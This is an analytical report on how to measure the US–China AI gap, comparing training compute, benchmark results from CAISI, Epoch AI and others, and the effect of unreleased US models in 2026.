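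The choice of what to count can reverse a ranking. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole, including experiments. It put OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion for 2024 and a projected total of about $9 billion for 2025. Epoch also estimated that GPT-4.5's final run cost about $400 million, which would be 8% of the 2024 total. Final runs seem to be a small part of research spending in both the US and China.

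### Comparing like with like

Comparisons usually set a precise, narrow figure from China, such as the cost of renting compute for one successful training run, against a vague, broad figure from the US, such as a year's spending. This mismatch nearly always makes the Chinese lab look more efficient than it is. The table shows how much the cost ratio depends on which figures are compared.

| US figure | Chinese figure | US ÷ Chinese |
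|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research computing, 2025 | V3's final run | about 735 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, AI Index cost estimate | V3's final run | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, GPU-hours | V3, GPU-hours | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Amodei's statement | V3's final run | roughly 4–9 |
| Anthropic's research computing, 2025 | MiniMax's, at an annual rate | 22 |
| Anthropic's research computing, 2025 | Z.ai's, at an annual rate | 11 |

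The first ratio is meaningless, though versions of it were common in early 2025. The GPU-hour comparison is the soundest, because Meta and DeepSeek both published their figures and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* judges V3 to be at least as good a model. The whole difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which gives it only an eleventh as many active parameters as Llama 3.1. DeepSeek and Meta got the same work out of each chip per second. V3's efficiency is a real achievement, but the comparison is with Meta, which chose not to use such a design for Llama 3.1. Google uses one for Gemini, and other closed US labs may too.

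The last two rows compare budgets, so they don't measure efficiency. Z.ai and MiniMax had weaker models than Anthropic in 2025, and a lab that is behind can skip many of the experiments the leader had to pay for. If MiniMax also trained on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, then Anthropic paid some of the cost of MiniMax's models.

A fair comparison would take two models of similar ability from about the same date and count the same stages of training for each, including reinforcement learning. It would measure compute in operations or GPU-hours (adjusted for the type of chip) before estimating dollar costs, since labs in the two countries pay different prices for chips. Money may not be the binding limit. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, and that the ban on shipments of advanced chips was. The comparison would also need to include each lab's total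 research compute over the same period and account for any other models whose outputs the lab used for training.

Outsiders have most of this for V3 and almost none of it for V4, K3 or any flagship from the three leading US labs. If Anthropic published the GPU-hours for a retired model such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it would reveal very little that still matters commercially, and outsiders could check Amodei's "few tens of millions" of dollars directly against DeepSeek's 2.788 million GPU-hours.

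## Measuring the capability gap between released models

Outsiders can test any released model, open or closed, so capability should be much easier to compare across countries than training cost. Even so, four estimates from spring 2026 of how far Chinese models trailed American ones look impossible to reconcile:

- 2.7%, in Stanford's AI Index Report 2026, which used votes from Arena, the leaderboard earlier known as Chatbot Arena
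- 3 to 6 months, in the *DeepSeek-V4* report, for DeepSeek's own model
- about 4 months, from Epoch AI, for the best open-weight models against the best closed ones
- about 8 months, from CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the last three cover different models and tests, and the first doesn't measure time.

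### What 2.7% means

Arena turns its users' votes between pairs of answers into scores on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, the share of votes it should win is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The best American model was 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one, or 2.7% of a score of roughly 1,450. Under the Elo formula, a 39-point lead means that users preferred the American model's answer in about 56% of comparisons, excluding ties.

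Only the 56% is meaningful, because Elo predictions depend on the difference between scores, not their ratio. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the predicted votes would stay the same, but the 2.7% gap would fall to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000, the gap would rise to about 9%.

A 56% win rate measures only which model's answers people prefer. Many users ask questions that both models handle well, and few voters check whether a long proof or program is correct.

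Other percentages in the news are hard to interpret for a related reason. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. A 6% gap could be a few weeks of progress or most of a year's, depending on how fast scores on the underlying tests are rising.

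### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI used a method inspired by item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare students. The models are the students and each benchmark task is an exam question. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is one point higher succeeds 73% of the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures. This lets it compare models that didn't all take the same tests. It needed to do so because its chart of progress over time combines 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

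CAISI tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains, weighting the domains equally and the benchmarks equally within each domain. Two of the benchmarks are held out, so developers can't train on the questions. One is PortBench, a CAISI-built benchmark in which a model rewrites a command-line tool in a different programming language. The other is a non-public set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. CAISI committed to the suite in advance, so it couldn't pick tests after seeing where V4-Pro did badly.

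The table compares V4-Pro with two American models, GPT-5.5 from April 2026 and Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
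| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All | Estimated ability | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI rescaled the abilities in the last row so that every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4-Pro, so its odds were better by a factor of

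3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12

On a task that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time. (CAISI's later reports describe the scale as a factor of ten for every 400 points, which gives 14 instead of 12. The difference is only rounding.)

The 12-to-1 figure applies to one task of a given difficulty. Most benchmarks also contain tasks that both models nearly always solve or nearly always fail, which makes the overall difference look smaller. On ARC-AGI-2, for instance, scores of 79% and 46% give an odds ratio of just over 4.

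CAISI estimated the gap in months by drawing a straight line through the scores of each country's frontier models over time. The American line is about eight months ahead of the Chinese one. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so comparing the two models directly gives the same gap.

### Near-parity on the tests DeepSeek chose

DeepSeek estimated its own lag at 3 to 6 months by comparing V4-Pro with American models on standard reasoning benchmarks. V4-Pro did better than GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), and slightly worse than GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026). Those dates suggest a lag of about 2 to 5 months, slightly shorter than DeepSeek's estimate.

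DeepSeek's headline estimate of the gap covers only reasoning. On agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, V4-Pro scored above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to Claude Opus 4.5 in DeepSeek's internal tests. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 about seven months before V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 about five months before. DeepSeek's own agent results therefore imply a gap closer to CAISI's estimate of eight months than the headline figure is.

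CAISI also looked at the full set of results that DeepSeek had published. Together, they put V4-Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The estimated gap was therefore two months using DeepSeek's choice of tests and eight months using CAISI's.

The choice of tests matters because the models are nearly level on some and far apart on others. V4-Pro matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest and came within three points on the other two, but every model in the table scored above 90% on these contests, so the contests now barely distinguish strong models. V4-Pro scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, and 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on ARC-AGI-2, whose questions DeepSeek could not easily prepare for.

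A developer can make its model look stronger without cheating. Any developer would rather report the tests on which its model does well, and it can legitimately train the model on problems similar to those in the benchmarks it knows customers look at. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, so at least that score was accurate.

The pattern also appeared before V4. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, 93.1% to 91.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

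Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. Overall, CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. That gap is smaller than the eight months for V4-Pro, but GLM-5.2 did no better than V4-Pro on PortBench, so the improvement came from other tests.

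### Turning scores into months

Epoch's estimate of a four-month gap comes from Edwards and Emberson (2026), *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. It is an average for January to May 2026, so it doesn't describe V4-Pro in particular. It compares open models with closed ones regardless of country, but this makes little difference because the best open models in that period were Chinese.

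Edwards and Emberson used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains that the ECI differs from CAISI's approach because Epoch estimates a slope for each benchmark as well as a difficulty. The slope shows how sharply scores on the benchmark rise as models improve.

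The gap in months depends on how one counts, even when everyone accepts the scores. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI when it came out in April 2026, which put it between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). K2.6 had therefore passed a model released eight months earlier but not one released five months earlier.

Measured lags tend to jump around because labs release models only every few months. An analyst can count back to the last American model that the Chinese one beat, which overstates the lag, or to the first one it failed to beat, which understates it. An analyst can also fit a trend line for each country and measure the time between the lines. scaling01 used all three methods for Kimi K3. The comparisons with individual American models gave lags of 4.4 and 5.3 months, and the trend lines gave 6.1. On Artificial Analysis's index, the same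 methods gave 1.2, 1.6 and 2.9 months.

Epoch's Edwards and Emberson found that open models were behind by 8 ECI points on average, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Open models took four months to match an earlier closed model, but OpenAI would take nearly seven months to improve by 8 points at the 14.3 points per year that scaling01 calculated for it. Much of the apparent disagreement between Epoch and CAISI could come from the choice between these two ways of converting the gap into months.

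The ECI scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for K2.6 ran from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The order of the models is often more certain than these ranges suggest. Epoch has since changed its method so that it can compare pairs of models directly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, although the two models' scores are only three points apart.

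### Objections to CAISI's estimate

Outsiders can't check a private test. CAISI hadn't published a full description of PortBench when it released the V4-Pro results, so readers couldn't judge whether the tasks were fair or the scoring was sound. Keeping the questions private keeps them out of training data. Outsiders can check a public test, but models may have trained on its questions.

American developers also had slightly more opportunity than Chinese ones to see CAISI's private tests, such as PortBench. CAISI ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled, but sent its questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. Business contracts normally forbid training on such data, and there is no sign that either company did.

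CAISI also has a stake in the results. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and warned against relying on foreign AI. An agency in that position could choose tests that favor American models, even if it reported every score accurately.

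The weighting happens to hurt V4-Pro. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only test in their domain, so each gets a fifth of the total weight, and PortBench gets a tenth. These three tests, where V4-Pro did worst relative to GPT-5.5, therefore make up half the weight of the nine-test suite. The three mathematics contests, where the two models were nearly level, share a fifth. This weighting is defensible, since school mathematics isn't obviously more important than hacking or abstract reasoning, but a different reasonable weighting would probably have given a smaller gap.

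CAISI also published results favorable to Chinese models. It found that V4-Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that GLM-5.2 was probably more resistant than other open models to hijacking by malicious instructions.

Evaluators with less of a stake have also found gaps of similar size. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that V4-Pro did worse on a simulated attack on a corporate network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not the best American model of its time at hacking. On shorter cyber tasks, AISI found a gap of only five months. Eight months is therefore at the high end of the credible estimates for V4-Pro, and DeepSeek's lower figure is reasonable only for the kinds of test that DeepSeek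 used.

### Kimi K3's uneven results

Three months after V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to have closed the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). In Arena's general text ranking, K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks at launch. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none covered cyber security, biology or very difficult mathematics. On Epoch's FrontierMath, which tests very difficult mathematics, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Using the early results, scaling01 estimated K3's ECI at 155.5, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

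Moonshot claimed less for K3 than some of the coverage did. Its launch post, quoted by Clark in *Import AI 465*, acknowledged that K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Clark thought K3's unevenness suggested some tuning to benchmarks at the expense of general ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so this is a competitor's opinion, though the cyber results from the following week are consistent with it.

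*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It also uses AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
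|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Full control of the target, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

K3 was clearly the best open model, but it was also clearly behind the best American ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that one reason for the gap is the difficulty of distillation, since Anthropic's safeguards block the kind of answers a competitor would need to copy.

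The evaluation was preliminary. The institutes could run only some of their tests on K3 before its weights were released, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. The American scores also come from versions without the usual safeguards, which block much of this work for ordinary customers.

Cyber skill is only one part of general ability, so K3 wasn't necessarily as far behind at writing or data analysis. But the large gap in cyber skill shows that a model can rank near the top of public leaderboards and still be far behind on something its developer didn't advertise.

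### How evaluators can understate open models

Tests can also underestimate a model. Its score depends on the prompt, the software that lets it use tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Evaluators who don't adjust these for a particular model can get less out of it than its developer or a determined user would. AISI acknowledges that its tests probably underestimate open models slightly for this reason.

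Z.ai recommends a prompt for mathematics that asks GLM-5.2 for an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence. CAISI used this prompt in its evaluation and found that the model's scores were 5–10% lower without it. An evaluator who gave every model the same generic prompt would have understated GLM-5.2's capability.

The hardware and file format can also affect measured scores. Many companies serve open models, sometimes in compressed versions that are cheaper to run and a little less accurate. CAISI avoided this problem by running the models itself with the developers' recommended settings. It used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve the same one, and checked that it could still reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores.

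Comparing models at equal token budgets also leaves out price. AISI gave each model 100 million tokens per attempt at the simulated network. At list prices, an attempt cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 and $1.19 for V4-Pro, so the same money would buy about 70 times as many attempts with V4-Pro. Extra attempts help much more if a model sometimes succeeds than if it keeps getting stuck at the same step, and AISI's tests don't establish which is true of V4-Pro.

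Users can also fine-tune open weights for a particular job and get better results than the released version gives. American companies allow some customisation of their closed models, but customers have less freedom than they would with open weights.

These effects are real, but they probably don't explain most of the gap. A generic set-up also holds back American models, whose developers build specialised software around them. GLM-5.2's prompt changed scores by 5–10%, whereas V4-Pro was 34 points behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench. It would be surprising if a different set-up raised V4-Pro from 44% to 78%, since DeepSeek had every reason to find such a set-up first.

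AISI also found that the gap narrowed when measured with a consistent method. In its cyber tests, it estimated that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, compared with 4 to 7 months for V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 in 2026. AISI probably underestimated open models in both years, so this bias is unlikely to explain the narrowing.

### The public gap in December 2026

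Kimi K3.1 Pro is now the leading Chinese model on general benchmarks. When Moonshot launched it in October, it overtook Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 3, 2026) is the newest measurement of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and looked for the first closed model to reach each open model's score. The open model K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which a closed model had first reached 177 days earlier.

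The lag was 52 days on October 23, when Moonshot's K3.1 Pro first became available through the API, and 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot released the weights. The lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese lab releases something better, so published estimates differ partly because they were made on different dates. By comparison, Raschka estimates that DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 95 days behind when their weights were released.

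Measuring the gap as the time since the release of the first American model with an equal or higher score gives the lowest of the usual estimates. The gap looks larger when measured in points. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models on the Intelligence Index by three points in October and by 11 to 12 in early December. New American flagships probably explain much of the increase, but Artificial Analysis also sometimes changes the tests in the index, so the two figures may not be comparable.

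Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI in November. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have 169, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 at 166. K3.1 Pro matches Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index. If it were equally capable overall, it would also score about 166 on the ECI, 8 points behind Fable 5.2, which is the same as the average gap in the spring.

K3.1 Pro may score slightly lower than predicted, as Kimi K3 did. scaling01 first predicted an ECI of 158.3 for K3 from its Intelligence Index result, but the actual benchmark results then gave 155.5. A similar shortfall would put K3.1 Pro at about 163, between Fable 5 from June (160) and Fable 5.1 from September. This rough guess suggests a lag of three to six months.

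It would also mean that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro passed 161, the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, in October. In July, scaling01 had projected from trend lines that Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, more than four months later.

The gap remains wider in cyber security, where the leading open model is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September. It scores 160 on Epoch's cyber version of the ECI, just below GPT-5.5's 162, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 171. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag at six to seven months. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

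Cyber scores have also become a poorer guide to general ability. Moonshot AI reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights, so a low score on hacking could now reflect a safety decision.

Private tests of ordinary office work would be more useful, and Epoch has run one. It gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and analysing data, with about as much context as a new employee would get. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first place. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks, but the open-weight models struggled even with those. Eleven tasks are too few to estimate the gap in months, but this result, like PortBench, suggests that public benchmarks make open models look more capable than they are.

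The public gap in early December 2026 is therefore probably between three and seven months. The low end comes from general benchmarks that developers know well, and the high end from cyber security. About five months is a reasonable single figure, since unfamiliar tests have usually shown Chinese models further behind than familiar ones. The gap could soon grow, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that it could reach up to nine months as the US tightens its restrictions on chips and distillation.

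## Unreleased US models and the correction they require

The public gap of three to seven months covers only models that outsiders can use. US labs have stronger models that they haven't released, and Chinese labs may have some too, so the gap between the two countries' best internal models could be larger or smaller than the public gap. Correcting for this is simple arithmetic, but it depends on the US internal lead, which is hard to estimate and keeps changing.

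### The formula and the parity condition

Start with a trend line through the scores of the best released US models. Every model has a place on this line: the date when released US models reached its score, or would reach it if the trend continued. Call today T, and let g be the public gap, u the US internal lead and c the Chinese internal lead, all in months. Then:

- the best released US model is at T
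- the best released Chinese model is at T − g
- the best internal US model is at T + u
- the best internal Chinese model is at T − g + c

The internal gap is the distance between the two internal models:

(T + u) − (T − g + c) = g + u − c

With g = 8, u = 3 and c = 1, the internal gap is 10 months. The other rows of the table each change one of those numbers.

| Case | g | u | c | Internal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
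| Starting case | 8 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Small public gap | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Large public gap | 14 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| US labs have just released their best models | 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| US labs are half a year ahead of their releases | 8 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Chinese labs have nothing better in reserve | 8 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Chinese labs hold back as much as US labs | 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Parity | 8 | 3 | 11 | 0 |

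The values of 4 and 14 months for the public gap are the smallest and largest that Epoch AI has measured between Chinese and US models since 2023. The average was 7 months.

Chinese labs match the internal US frontier only if c = g + u, which is 11 months in the starting case. They match the best released US model if c = g, which is eight months. A secret Chinese model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore be big news, but it wouldn't show that China had caught up with the internal US frontier.

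A US lab's decision to release or withhold a model changes the public gap (g) and the US internal lead (u) but not their sum. Suppose a lab withdraws its best model, which was two months ahead of the next best. Then g falls from eight months to six, and u rises from three to five. The sum is still 11 months and no lab has become better or worse, but someone who follows only public leaderboards would think China had gained two months. An analyst who takes g from one date and u from another can make a similar mistake.

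### How long finished models wait

The usual delay between finishing a model and releasing it gives a first estimate of u. Suppose a lab finishes a better model every four months, each four months further along the trend, and releases each one after two months. Its best internal model is then four months ahead of its best released model half the time and level with it the other half, so the lead averages two months, the same as the delay. The average lead equals the delay under any release schedule if progress is steady.

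OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. More recent delays seem to be shorter. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists when outside testers first got access to each model. For GPT-4o, that was early March 2024, about two and a half months before its launch. That date is only a rough guide to when the model was finished, because testers often get earlier versions.

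Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. This implies a gap between training and release of roughly two to five months if he meant the June 2024 version, or six to nine months if he meant the October update.

### Models that US labs held back in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to everyone, so the public waited about two months for that level of capability. Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 on Epoch's ECI implies a similar gap, since it was about three points above GPT-5.5, or two to three months of progress at 14 points a year.

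Comparing Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's earlier models makes the lead look much larger. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. Some of that was probably catching up with OpenAI, so a comparison between countries should use the best released model from any US lab as its baseline.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a less clear case. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved it after alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. If the two models are similar in ability, shelving GPT-6.1 delayed public access to that level of ability by one to two months.

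Some of this autumn's results in mathematics and computer science also came from unreleased models. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits an internal Claude model with finding the core of the algorithm on October 16, without human input. The algorithm refuted a well-known conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Anthropic's next flagship, Fable 5.2, came out 24 days after the discovery. According to Radar Digital, Google DeepMind announced on December 2 that a team of agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 had produced a proof in number theory.

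These results show that the labs have impressive unreleased systems, but the results are hard to convert into a lead in months. A lab can get a proof by running a model for much longer than a customer could afford. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who suggests that AI companies use something like 10,000 times more compute with their models than the public does. Even a lab that has released its best model can therefore get better results from it than outsiders can.

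### The export order of June 2026

For 18 days in June, the US government decided which American models were publicly available. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that the order applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) says officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic complied but disputed the government's reasoning.

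Anthropic couldn't quickly check every user's nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone but kept its weaker models available. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review. *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (王, 2026), a Chinese commentary, lists the conditions: Anthropic promised to cooperate with government reviews of new models and to report security risks, and the department kept the power to reimpose the restrictions.

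Fable 5 scores 160 on the ECI. If GPT-5.5 was the next best model available, at about 158, the order briefly shortened the public gap by a little under two months and lengthened the US internal lead by the same amount. Correcting for this was easy because Fable 5 was publicly known and many people had already used it. It is much harder to correct for a model that a lab has never announced.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

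The best evidence on unannounced models comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator. METR had the equivalent of two to three full-time staff inside Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

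METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR relied mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

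新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) describes the four unreleased models listed in the appendix. One dates from 2022 and must be long obsolete. Anthropic trained the other three, Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026. Model 4 scored 178.6, higher than any model Anthropic had released by then. The table converts Model 4's lead into months at the old and new rates of progress.

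| Released model | AECI score | Model 4's lead | At 15 points a year | At 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 174.5 | 4.1 points | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 172.5 | 6.1 points | 4.9 months | 2.5 months |

Opus 5.5 is the better baseline because it was level on Epoch's index with GPT-6 Astra, the best OpenAI model then available. The US internal lead in early November was therefore at least two to three months, and more if OpenAI or Google had a better model than Model 4. Model 4's score is slightly uncertain because METR found that three of the 15 benchmarks contained broken or extremely hard questions, and leaving them out would raise it by 1.1 points.

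Model 4 could be Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. This is a guess, but the dates fit, and Fable 5.2 is five points above Opus 5.5 on Epoch's index, which is close to Model 4's lead. If it is right, Anthropic released the model one to six weeks after finishing it, and most of the lead that METR had documented disappeared four days after METR's report.

The unreleased models also affected METR's estimate of the trend. Anthropic had suggested in August that the improvement might be a one-off jump. METR tested this by fitting two forecasts, one with a single jump and one with lasting acceleration, to the scores of Mythos 5 and earlier models. It then compared both with the scores of four later models. The lasting-acceleration forecast missed by 1.9 points on average, while the single-jump forecast missed by 3.9. Three of the four later models were unreleased, so outsiders couldn't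 have run this test. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still have argued for a single jump.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

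METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't judge it. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material included a table forecasting the scores of Anthropic's models over the coming months, which would have been the most useful page in the document for estimating u.

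Anthropic's public statements had also been more reassuring than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In the system card for Opus 5.5, dated September 22, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling due to AI. On November 10 it said in an amended filing for its share sale that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

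Faster progress inside a lab can increase u even if release delays stay the same. At 15 points a year, a two-month delay leaves the public 2.5 points behind. At 29 points a year, the same delay leaves it 4.8 points behind, which an analyst still using the old trend would count as nearly four months. Released models will show the faster pace only after the delay.

### Why labs wait and why they hurry

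Safety reviews and government requests can both delay a release, as happened with GPT-6.1 and Fable 5. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between public and internal models makes it harder for society to understand AI and respond to it, and concentrates the most powerful systems in fewer hands.

A shortage of chips can also delay a release, because a lab may not be able to serve a very large model to millions of customers even if it can run the model for its own staff. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous flagship.

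The same chips can also speed up the lab's own research. In informal surveys, Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up from AI at 1.3 to 1.4 times in spring 2025, about 5 times with Mythos 5 in June 2026 and about 12 times with Model 4 in October. Such self-reports can be badly wrong. In a trial METR ran in 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

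A figure near 12 is at least consistent with METR's main estimate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.) Progress comes from training compute and from better methods. Compute was not growing any faster than before, so methods had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding a method takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, then

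speed of finding methods ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

and labour has to rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner when a lab works faster. If a model really does that much for a lab's researchers, the lab has a strong reason to give them chips that could have served customers. Keeping the model private also prevents rivals from distilling it.

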